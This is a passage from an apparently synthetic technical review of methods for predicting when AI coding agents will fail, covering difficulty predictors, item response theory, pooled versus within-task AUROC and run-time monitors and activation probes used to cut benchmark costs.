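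So the link between large solutions and failure is probably real, but the score for repository measurements is doubtful. Unfortunately, users have only the repository measurements.

Checking would take little effort, since the runs are public. One could give a predictor only the repository's name and see how close it gets to 0.839, or put all of a repository's tasks on the same side of the split, as Srinivasan and colleagues do. Their data include the same model in the same scaffold, on tasks from SWE-Rebench. But before a run starts, their predictor uses only eight simple counts from the problem statement, so their results don't show how well measurements of the repository or the solution would predict failures in new repositories.

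Lee and colleagues come closer to testing on unseen repositories. When choosing their predictor's settings, they kept all tasks from a repository in the same split, but some repositories appeared in both the final training and test data. Their predictor picked the harder of two tasks 72% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 68% of the time on newer tasks from SWE-bench-Live, compared with 50% for guessing.

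The same question applies to Ge and colleagues, who also split by task, holding out a fifth of each benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, 231 of the 500 tasks come from a single project, Django, and the rating instructions name the repository. Holding out a whole benchmark is a tougher test. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score fell from 0.763 to 0.696, but the drop could have other causes, such as differences in the kind of task.

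Defect predictors often did much worse on projects outside their training data, which is a good reason to check whether predictors of agent failure do too. A company's private code will be outside such a predictor's training data unless the company has already run the agent on that code many times.

### Comparing the two scores

Al-Haque and Johnson's score of 0.863, compared with Ge and colleagues' 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, doesn't show that simple counts predict failure better than language models. Al-Haque and Johnson studied one agent, so a predictor with no information about the tasks scores 0.5. Ge and colleagues studied many agents of different strengths, and such a predictor scores 0.718 on their data. The studies also differ in other ways, so subtracting these baselines doesn't make the scores comparable.

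The two studies predict different outcomes. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues predict whether an agent solved a task in one recorded attempt, which depends partly on luck and on the benchmark's imperfect tests. Al-Haque and Johnson predict whether any of several attempts succeeded. This outcome is steadier but depends on the number of attempts. Together AI ran four attempts per task for SWE-Smith and eight for SWE-Rebench. The agent's single-attempt success rates were almost the same, at 59% and 58%, but it solved 65% of SWE-Smith tasks and 74% of SWE-Rebench tasks at least once. A predictor could therefore score slightly better just by identifying which collection a task came from. The gain can't be large, however, because XGBoost scored about 0.85 at predicting whether at least half of the attempts would succeed.

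The tasks differ too. The agent always solved or always failed more than four-fifths of Al-Haque and Johnson's tasks, and these are easier to tell apart than tasks it solves about half the time. Al-Haque and Johnson also had 36,615 training tasks, about 90 times as many as Ge and colleagues had on SWE-bench Verified. A fair comparison would require running both methods on the same tasks and repositories and computing the AUROC separately for each agent.

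## Predicting difficulty on new benchmarks and for new models

The designer of a new benchmark may have no results from similar tasks to learn from. Ge and colleagues left a whole benchmark out of training, but the remaining benchmarks were also about coding. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026; "rollout" means a run) covers a much wider range, with 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including web navigation, competition mathematics, cybersecurity and office work. Its 497 agents combine 216 models with 90 scaffolds.

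### Difficulty within a benchmark

Krsteski and Meyer fit item response theory to the results, which gives every task a difficulty. They then standardize the difficulties within each benchmark:

z = (task's difficulty − benchmark's average difficulty) / benchmark's standard deviation

A task with z = 1 is one standard deviation harder than the average task in its own benchmark, whether that benchmark is easy or hard. Correctly predicting which benchmarks are harder therefore does not improve accuracy in predicting z.

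The predictor starts from a text that describes the task, the environment and the actions open to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads this text and writes out its reasoning about it, up to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Krsteski and Meyer compare three kinds of feature:

- the length of the original text
- an embedding of the reasoning
- the entropy of the reasoning, which measures how uncertain another language model is about each next token.

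At each point in the reasoning, a small model called Qwen3-8B-Base assigns a probability p to each possible next token. The entropy at that point is −Σ p log p, which is 0 if one token is certain, 0.69 if two are equally likely, and 4.6 if a hundred are. Harder tasks might lead to less predictable reasoning. The full predictor adds entropies from four more small models, measures of how much the five models disagree, and details of the text's structure and the benchmark.

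Computing the features doesn't require the reference solution, so a user could do it before starting an agent. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing them for 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, while measuring the tasks' difficulty with ten runs each takes about 100 million.

### A good AUROC without any information about tasks

Krsteski and Meyer avoid AUROC as their main score because a predictor can do well on it while knowing nothing about the tasks. Item response theory scores each run by the agent's ability θ minus the task's predicted difficulty d. Pick a successful run at random, by agent a on task t, and a failed run, by agent a′ on task t′. AUROC is the chance that the success has the higher score:

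AUROC = P(θₐ − dₜ > θₐ′ − dₜ′)

If every task has the same predicted difficulty, dₜ and dₜ′ cancel:

AUROC = P(θₐ > θₐ′)

If a predictor scores runs only by how strong the agent is, its AUROC is the chance that a random successful run came from a stronger agent than a random failed run, with ties counted as half. This is above one half because strong agents succeed more often. Suppose one agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and another solves 20. The strong agent produced 80% of the successes and the weak agent produced 80% of the failures, so the success came from the stronger agent in 64% of pairs. In another 32%, the same agent produced both runs, which adds half of 0.32. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though the predictor uses no information about the tasks.

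Krsteski and Meyer tried several useless or nearly useless sets of difficulties on their real data.

| Difficulty given to each task | AUROC | Pairs within a benchmark in the right order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fitted to all the results (oracle) | 0.937 | 100% |
| Average of its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Another task's, at random | 0.610 | 50% |

Two rows have 0% because a tie between two tasks counts as wrong. Assigning difficulties at random gets half the pairs of tasks right but has a lower AUROC than giving every task the same difficulty. This is because the random differences sometimes outweigh a real gap between two agents.

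This is a good reason to be cautious about a pooled AUROC, but it doesn't overturn Ge and colleagues' results. Their predictor beat a baseline that ignores the tasks. They also tested it on new tasks one benchmark at a time, so a benchmark's average difficulty could not help the predictor.

### Familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer ran two tests. In the first, they used cross-validation with 50 random parts (folds), so the training data always included tasks from the same benchmarks as the test tasks. In the second, they left out one whole benchmark at a time. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty.

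| Features | Random folds | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A correlation of 0.225 is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in rank. Krsteski and Meyer also compared several types of regression, and the correlations were slightly higher. In that comparison, ridge regression picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% of the time on unseen ones, versus 50% for guessing.

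Results also vary widely across unseen benchmarks. In the same comparison, ridge regression had a mean correlation of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.26 across 17 benchmarks, so on a few of them its ranking was probably no better than chance. As in the 622 cross-project trials, transfer works for some targets and not for others, and a designer with no results yet can't tell whether it will work for the new benchmark.

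More flexible methods did not predict better on unseen benchmarks. Linear regression had the highest correlation there (0.295) and a random forest the lowest (0.130), although the random forest had the highest on random folds (0.475). Using more small models to measure entropy improved the results steadily only on familiar benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer suspect that the small models are all sensitive to how each benchmark phrases its tasks, and that adding more of them reinforces this.

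Even with a perfect ranking, a designer would not know how many of the new tasks agents will solve, because standardization removes the overall level of difficulty. That level depends partly on the grading, as Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) show in *Messier*, a larger collection of results from 30 benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, HarveyAI-Lab, has 1,000 legal tasks with about 60 checks each, and an agent must pass every check to solve a task. If the checks were independent, an agent with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 60 about 5% of the time. Checks on the same piece of work tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure would be higher, but the same tasks would still look far easier if the benchmark gave credit for passing most of the checks.

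### Contaminated and impossible tasks

A large prediction error can point to a problem with the evaluation. If agents fail a task that looks easy, its tests may be faulty or its description may leave out something essential. If they solve a task that looks hard, the model may have seen the answer in training (contamination). Krsteski and Meyer therefore subtract predicted difficulty from observed difficulty and examine the difference.

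They illustrate this with two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had discussed in an audit of the benchmark, and both remainders have the expected sign. The predicted difficulty was 0.05 for each task. The first task's description omits necessary information. Only 9% of attempts succeeded, and its difficulty was 1.46, a remainder of +1.41. The second task is an example of contamination. Its success rate was 72% and its difficulty was −0.51, a remainder of −0.56.

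Two tasks are very little evidence, and the predictor contributed almost nothing because it gave both the same difficulty, close to the benchmark's average. The remainders therefore reflect only that agents failed one task often and solved the other fairly often, and failure rates alone may work about as well. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Computing the remainder for all the audited tasks would show whether it identifies the faulty ones better than the failure rate does. Either method requires running agents first, so it can help clean up a benchmark but not predict failures.

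### General demand scales

The best evidence that predictions can transfer to new benchmarks comes from language models answering questions without tools or scaffolds. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more, using a system called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. For example, a question about where a character will look for a marble that someone has moved might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

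GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers added a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a random forest to predict from these 19 numbers whether the model would answer correctly. They compared these forests with a Llama model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a random forest that used simple word embeddings. The table gives average AUROCs, with more weight on the more accurate models.

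| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings and the trained Llama model predicted equally well. Predictions from the ratings worsened much less on new benchmarks, probably because "needs a lot of logical reasoning" means the same thing on every benchmark, while a phrase that signals an easy question on one may not do so on another. For some of the stronger models, predictions from the embeddings were worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o.

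Each predictor covers a single model, so differences in ability between models can't inflate these scores, but differences in difficulty between benchmarks might. GPT-4o answered 27% of the questions correctly in a chemistry benchmark and 99% in one on date arithmetic, so a predictor can raise its score by recognising the easy benchmarks when questions from several are scored together. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer would want that information, but Krsteski and Meyer's target excludes it, so an AUROC of 0.747 and a rank correlation of 0.225 can't be compared directly.

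The probabilities from the demand ratings were also fairly accurate. The average gap between predicted and observed success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

Predictions transferred less well for models trained to reason at length before answering. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while that for GPT-4o fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. The researchers think this is probably because the benchmarks contained few questions hard enough to challenge the best models and left many combinations of demands uncovered. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the lack of hard questions would matter even more for them.

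Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for a general audience, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. This appears to be a misreading of the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks.

None of these tests involved agents. The version that Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* mentions agents only as a possible extension. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the approach to jobs, but it also tests models on their own and warns that a scaffold can make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, software can keep track of objects out of view so that the model doesn't have to remember them. Rating the difficulty of an agent's task is also harder than rating that of a question, because much of the difficulty may lie in files or web pages that the task description doesn't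 mention.

### New models and the level of success

New models are released every few months, but a predictor's training data contain only older ones. The obvious test is to train a predictor on results from agents available by some date, then predict which tasks a later agent will fail before anyone runs it. No published study appears to have done this. Ge and colleagues predict only for new combinations of known models and scaffolds. Krsteski and Meyer have results for agents from 2023 to 2026 but estimate difficulty from all of them together. ADeLe cannot make predictions about a new model without that model's own answers.

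In theory, a new model should make some predictions less accurate than others. The table shows the results of applying the item response formula to three tasks and two agents.

| Task's difficulty | Success rate, older agent (ability 0) | Success rate, newer agent (ability 3) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 12% | 73% |
| 4 | 2% | 27% |

The order of the tasks is the same for both agents, but the older agent's success rates are useless as forecasts of the newer agent's rates. This is a form of dataset shift. Bangash and colleagues found a similar pattern in defect prediction, where AUROC was steady over time while F1 changed with the share of defective records.

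*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) comes closest to a test on real agents over time. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 50 agents were on the leaderboard at its launch in October 2025, and 51 more joined over the next three and a half months. For each newcomer, Ndzomga selected some of the tasks using only the earlier agents' results, then predicted the newcomer's score on the whole benchmark from its results on those tasks. The paper repeats this test on seven other benchmarks.

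With the best method of selecting tasks for each benchmark, the predicted ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.90 with the true one. The predicted scores were less reliable, explaining 71% of the variation in true scores, compared with 90% when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time regardless of date. Picking the best method afterwards inflates these results a little. Averaged over all methods, the correlation was 0.85 and the predicted scores explained 52% of the variation. The experiment also ranks agents rather than tasks, and a new agent has to attempt part of the benchmark before its score can be predicted. Ndzomga warns that a big jump in ability can make the selected tasks obsolete.

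Studies of language models without scaffolds suggest that scores are harder to predict for stronger models than for models that are merely newer. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested 11 ways to estimate a model's score on a benchmark from a few of its questions. When the new model was stronger than those in the training data, few methods beat the model's average on a random sample of questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found much the same when it trained on weaker models and tested on the top 30%. But *DISCO* (2025), which trained on older models and tested on newer ones, ranked the newer models almost perfectly (0.98) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. This difference may be because newer models are often no stronger than the best older ones.

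A few results from a new model make predictions of its other scores much more accurate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts new models' scores on whole benchmarks from those of older models. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error was 12 percentage points with one known score and 3.7 with ten. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecasts agents' overall scores from a model's release date, without any results from that model. Such a forecast could supply the ability in the item response formula, and older agents' results could supply the difficulties. The formula would then give a prediction for each task before the new agent's first run, if the same tasks stay hard.

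### Do the same tasks stay hard?

Lee and colleagues' comparison is encouraging because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had almost the same order of difficulty for older and newer agents. However, they compared failure rates averaged over groups of agents, which cancels out each agent's peculiarities. Someone who wants to use a particular new agent has to predict its peculiarities as well.

Individual models differ much more. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models about 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar code, with five runs each. The task scores of the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 ahead on six. With only five runs, luck could explain some of the difference, but probably not gaps that large on so many tasks.

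In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), four models each solved 43 of 61 tasks. The median overlap between two models' failures was only 20%, but this figure excludes the tasks that no model solved. Any two models had different results on 6 to 14 tasks, so they shared 11 to 15 of their 18 failures. If failures were spread at random, they would share about five. Knowing one model's failures therefore helps considerably in predicting another's, mostly because there are tasks that none of the four solved.

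Older agents' results are less helpful for predicting the failures of a much stronger model. If every older agent failed two tasks, their results don't show which of the two is harder, and a stronger agent's remaining failures will mostly be among such tasks. Ndzomga found that selecting only the hardest tasks gave by far the worst predictions. With no past successes to learn from, a predictor would have to rank the tasks that every older agent failed using their descriptions or solutions. Some of these tasks will never become easier, because their tests are faulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found 12 tasks that no agent solved even though the correct change was in one file and at most ten lines long.

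A new scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves, sometimes without raising its overall score, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). The effect varies by benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that models rank in the same order under different scaffolds, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results scored 0.85 and one on web navigation scored 0.15, though the web figure is very uncertain. For coding tasks, *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that the model mattered more than the scaffold.

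### Changing causes of failure

Two agents can fail the same task for different reasons. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) sorted failed coding runs by the stage at which they went wrong. Weaker models often never found the relevant code. The five more capable models found the right place but edited it incorrectly in 53% to 72% of their failures. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of server programming, counted 76 failures from missing file paths for the small model Qwen3-8B and 19 for GPT-5, whose errors were more often in the program's logic.

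A predictor could become less accurate as agents improve, even if the overall ranking of tasks hardly changed. Code is hard to find in a large, deeply nested repository, so repository size may predict failure well for agents that struggle to locate the relevant code. Once agents can find it, size may predict little, while the subtlety of the correct change may matter more. Just-in-time defect predictors are subject to the same kind of drift.

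Old failures may also include few examples of the problems that stronger agents have. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gives agents a series of requests about the same program, some of which correct or contradict earlier ones. The best agents often broke working features. Weaker agents mostly missed requirements, partly because they failed before building enough for a later edit to break.

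## Predicting failure while an agent is running

Once an agent has started a task, a monitor can also use the agent's steps so far to predict whether the run will fail. Recent papers report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for such predictions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a predictor can reach these scores by identifying which tasks are hard, without detecting which runs are going wrong.

### How monitors work

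Many monitors compute features from the agent's steps so far. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses several hundred. Some count the agent's actions, such as files read, edits made and tests run. Others describe repeated actions and error messages, summarise the text, or measure how much the agent's work overlaps with the reference solution, if the benchmark has one. After every step, one classifier estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure. The run stops as soon as either estimate reaches a threshold, such as 95%.

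EarlyEval is meant to make benchmarks cheaper to run, not to rescue failing runs, so its prediction replaces the real result. Shi and colleagues trained it on other agents' runs of the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early, predicted 95% of those correctly and saved 26% of all steps. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. For this purpose, recognising a hard task works as well as recognising a bad run. However, a monitor that relies on task difficulty may record a failure when a new agent would have solved a task that earlier agents failed.

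Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a state machine, which is a map of the kinds of step that can follow each other:

1. Replace each message in the recorded runs with a label for its type, such as "search", "edit" or "submit".
2. Create one state for each label, plus a starting state.
3. Connect two states if the second kind of step directly followed the first in the recorded runs, ignoring most connections that occurred only once.
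4. Trace a new run through the machine. Record how often it visits each state, how many errors occur there and how unusual its moves are.
5. Train a classifier to predict failure from these records.

The state machine for one large set of coding runs has only 25 states. A failing agent may, for example, alternate between searching and editing without reaching "submit".

This method reached an AUROC of 0.941 on customer-service tasks for a telephone company and 0.799 on coding tasks. But both scores are for complete runs, when it is too late to prevent a failure. Halfway through the coding runs, the AUROC was 0.726. Cho and colleagues also built a simple alarm from two of the features. Its F1 score on the coding runs was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would score, because 84% of the runs failed.

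A third kind of monitor uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from one of these lists. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logistic regression probe on the activations at the end of each action to predict whether the run will fail. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, the probe's AUROC was already 0.86 after the first action. Predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour were barely better than guessing at that point.

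A score of 0.86 after one action is surprising, since the agent has had little time to make a mistake. Perhaps the activations reflect how hard the task is for the model.

### The two-task example

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this possibility with two SWE-bench Verified tasks from the Django project. An agent attempted each task ten times, failing the first task once and the second nine times. A predictor that used each task's failure rate as the risk score for its runs would give every run of the first task 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9.

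With ten failed runs and ten successful ones, there are 100 pairs to compare.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Second task | First task | 81 | 81 (right order) |
| Either task | Same task | 18 | 9 (ties) |
| First task | Second task | 1 | 0 (wrong order) |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. The within-task AUROC is 0.50, because all runs of the same task have the same score.

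In general, pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC of all other pairs

The weight w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model and the same task. If model–task combination u has Fᵤ failed runs and Sᵤ successful ones, then

w = Σ(Fᵤ × Sᵤ) / (ΣFᵤ × ΣSᵤ).

In the example, w is 0.18 and the AUROC of the other 82 pairs is 81/82, or about 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

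With many tasks, w becomes tiny because each failed run can be compared with only a few successful runs of its own task, but with thousands from other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured w in public collections of repeated runs. SWE-agent and SWE-rebench contain coding runs, while LiveClawBench covers assistant work in ten domains. Another collection comes from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), a study of models' activations in which two models, including Laguna-XS.2, each attempted each of 500 coding tasks ten times.

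| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Model–task combinations with both outcomes | Same-task pairs (w) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-agent | 3 | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | 1 | 6,306 | 67,074 | 28% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 | 134 | 6,834 | 22% | 0.009% |
| Laguna-XS.2 runs | 1 | 500 | 5,000 | 41% | 0.068% |

In all four, more than 99.93% of the pairs compare different tasks or different models. If a monitor for the Laguna runs went from guessing on same-task pairs to ranking them all correctly, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003. The share of same-task pairs was somewhat larger in tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, but still at most 0.16%.

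### Pooled and within-task scores

The researchers trained a monitor on simple features of the SWE-agent runs, such as message lengths, errors and repetition. They tested it on tasks outside its training data and compared it with an oracle that scores each run only by how often the same model failed its other attempts at the task.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor, after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
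| Monitor, after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Monitor, after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Monitor, after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Oracle, before the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The oracle's pooled score is higher than those of nearly all published monitors, so a high pooled score doesn't show whether a monitor relies on task difficulty. The oracle also needs earlier attempts at the same task. On new tasks, predicting failure from only the problem's text and the repository's name gave a pooled AUROC of 0.598. The monitor did better after two turns, so watching a run provides some information about a new task. The within-task scores suggest that little of this early information is about the particular run.

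On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own difficulty and domain labels for each task predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Monitors scored 0.73 to 0.75 pooled and 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks. Differences in ability between models contributed little here, since predicting from the model's identity alone gave 0.568.

On LiveClawBench, the failure rate of the other attempts alone predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding features of the entire current run raised the AUROC to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103, so it slightly improved the ranking of runs without making the predicted probabilities more accurate.

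### Published monitors and probes

Poor results from the researchers' own monitor would be weak evidence about better monitors, so they also tested published systems. The code for the state-machine method was unavailable, so they rebuilt the method from its description. On complete SWE-agent runs, their version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its AUROC was 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within tasks.

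Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used EarlyEval's public code to retrain it on SWE-rebench. Unlike the original experiment, theirs used test tasks that were not in the training data. Before the agent had done anything, EarlyEval's pooled score was as high as 0.72. The within-task scores of its versions were between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps. By the end of the run, the pooled score reached 0.77, but the within-task score was still below 0.58.

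The probes of internal activations did no better. The researchers trained them on runs of the 500 coding tasks, after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for the other model, Qwen3.6-35B. Probes could almost perfectly identify which repository the agent was working on from the same activations, so they were able to find information that was there. A predictor that used only the length of the run so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best Laguna probe at all four points, but its within-task AUROC was 0.50.

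The Laguna test had enough data to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, so a weaker signal, such as a true AUROC of 0.53, could have gone undetected.

These results cast doubt on the early scores that Ruan and colleagues report but don't refute them, because the two groups used different tasks and models. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Ruan and colleagues' AUROC for the small model Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. That rise is harder to explain by task difficulty alone, since an easy task should look easy from the start. Ruan and colleagues ran every task four or eight times, so their data would allow a direct check that compares runs of the same task.

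### Checkpoints that depend on the end of the run

Some scores for early prediction are also too high because a checkpoint set at a fraction of a run reveals the run's final length. Cho and colleagues set checkpoints at 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of each run. The 25% checkpoint falls at turn 5 in a run of 20 turns and at turn 25 in a run of 100. Failed runs are often longer, so a higher turn number at the same checkpoint is a clue that the run will fail.

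This state-machine method was the predictor whose score fell from 0.630 at the quarter mark to 0.566 at a fixed turn when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied it to the SWE-agent runs. The method scored 0.571 at a checkpoint based on the number of tokens, while final length alone scored 0.614. About half of the method's apparent advantage over guessing at the quarter mark therefore came from the leak.

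Scores at fixed checkpoints cover different sets of runs, because short runs included at turn 2 have ended by turn 20. A rising score could just mean that the remaining runs are easier to classify. But among 63,657 SWE-agent runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so later steps contain more information about how the run will end.

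### Weaker and stronger models

The rise did not occur on SWE-rebench, where the model was the much stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B. The monitor's within-task score there stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20. Giving the SWE-agent monitor the same features as the SWE-rebench one hardly changed its scores, so the choice of features is unlikely to explain the difference.

The strength of the model may matter more. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the correlation between a model's ability and the within-task AUROC was −0.662, so failures tended to be harder to predict for stronger models. Among the SWE-agent runs, the score after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. A weak agent may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while a strong agent's failed run can look competent until its solution fails the tests.

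The evidence for this is weaker than the correlation suggests. LiveClawBench has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. With so few pairs, a score of 0.44 for one of the best models is not evidence that its failures look like successes. The 17 models also differ in ways other than ability, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe the link only as an association. If the link holds for current models, monitors will become less useful as agents improve, unless the monitors improve too.

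### The same effect in reasoning

A similar gap between pooled and within-task scores appears when language models reason through a question without tools. An earlier paper had reported that a probe could predict from a model's first four tokens whether it would solve a maths problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt the probe on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, and got 0.849 across all problems. On the 22 problems with enough failures and successes, the AUROC within each problem averaged 0.496. It stayed near chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens.

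The pooled score fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token. If the probe had detected how an attempt was going, its score should have risen as the model wrote more. Bulut concludes that the probe picked up traces of the question, which fade as the answer gets longer.

Bulut also scored 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 using only the results of other attempts at the same problem. Most problems had just one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers on probes have reported.

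On three of the 22 problems, however, a probe fitted to that problem alone could distinguish failures from successes after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. The model rarely failed these problems, so the probe was detecting an unusual mistake rather than the common kind of failure on hard problems.

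Other signals also do poorly at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure of a model's certainty about its words had an AUROC of 0.799 when answers to all questions were pooled, but only 0.583 among answers to the same question. *ReasonOps* (2026) reports that models asked to check their own reasoning had an AUROC of 0.512 among answers to the same problem, because they called wrong answers correct about as often as they did right answers.

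### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

A monitor with a modest score might still save money. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs to solve as many different tasks as possible within a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy picked an unsolved task and drew one of that task's recorded runs at random. The run's tokens came out of the budget, and the task counted as solved if the run had succeeded.

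They first compared ways of choosing tasks. The simplest took the tasks in turn. A fixed ranking ordered tasks by another model's success rate on each one, divided by the task's average cost. An adaptive method (Thompson sampling) started from the other model's results and updated its estimates after every run. It included some randomness so that it also tried tasks with uncertain estimates. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B with 2 million tokens.

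| How the policy chose tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| In turn | 53.0 |
| Fixed ranking from another model | 166.6 |
| Adaptive method | 162.0 |
| Using the true success rates | 172.9 |

The ranking did well because the two models tended to fail on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates. Results from other models don't always help, however. On SWE-rebench, the adaptive method solved 46.1 tasks when it started from the results of the older SWE-agent models, and 52.5 when it started with no information.

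The researchers then tested stopping suspicious runs, using Laguna-XS.2 and the state-machine monitor after five turns. They chose the alarm threshold on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. A policy that stopped suspicious runs but took tasks in turn solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the adaptive method, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn without a monitor. Adding the monitor to the adaptive method lowered the average number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, which could be chance.

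In simulations of monitors of different quality, stopping Laguna-XS.2 runs after five turns began to help when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors tested in the study scored 0.50 to 0.55. If a monitor made most of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00.

The requirement depends heavily on the set of tasks and the budget. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets of 2 to 10 million and became useful only at 25 million. This is probably because a small budget covers only the easiest of the 6,306 tasks, and runs on those seldom fail. The range of 0.84 to 0.93, found for one model on one set of tasks, is therefore not a general standard.

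The goal of the replay also favours choosing tasks over stopping runs. A company with a long list of minor bugs may be happy to have the easy ones fixed first, but someone who needs a particular bug fixed can't substitute an easier one. The policies that ranked tasks by cost also used each task's average cost from the complete records, which a real user would not have. But the replay also favoured the monitor, by counting only the tokens a stopped run had already used. None of this involved live agents, so it doesn't show how users would respond to an alarm.

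### Tasks that always fail and monitors that wait

Within-task AUROC leaves out every task that an agent always solves or always fails, which is 59% to 78% of the model–task combinations in the four collections. A monitor that stopped every run of an impossible task could save a lot of money, but those runs would not count toward its within-task score. Nobody needs a monitor to decide against another attempt if earlier ones have already shown that the task is impossible, but if the task is new, a few turns of a real run may be a cheap way to find out how hard it is.

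Some monitors also avoid the early steps, where the evidence is weakest. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. It is a small language model trained to predict failure from the problem statement and the agent's last eight steps. Part of its training used pairs of runs of the same task at a similar stage, one successful and one failed, so the model had to learn some difference other than task difficulty. It also learned to estimate how many of the failing tests the agent's current code would pass.

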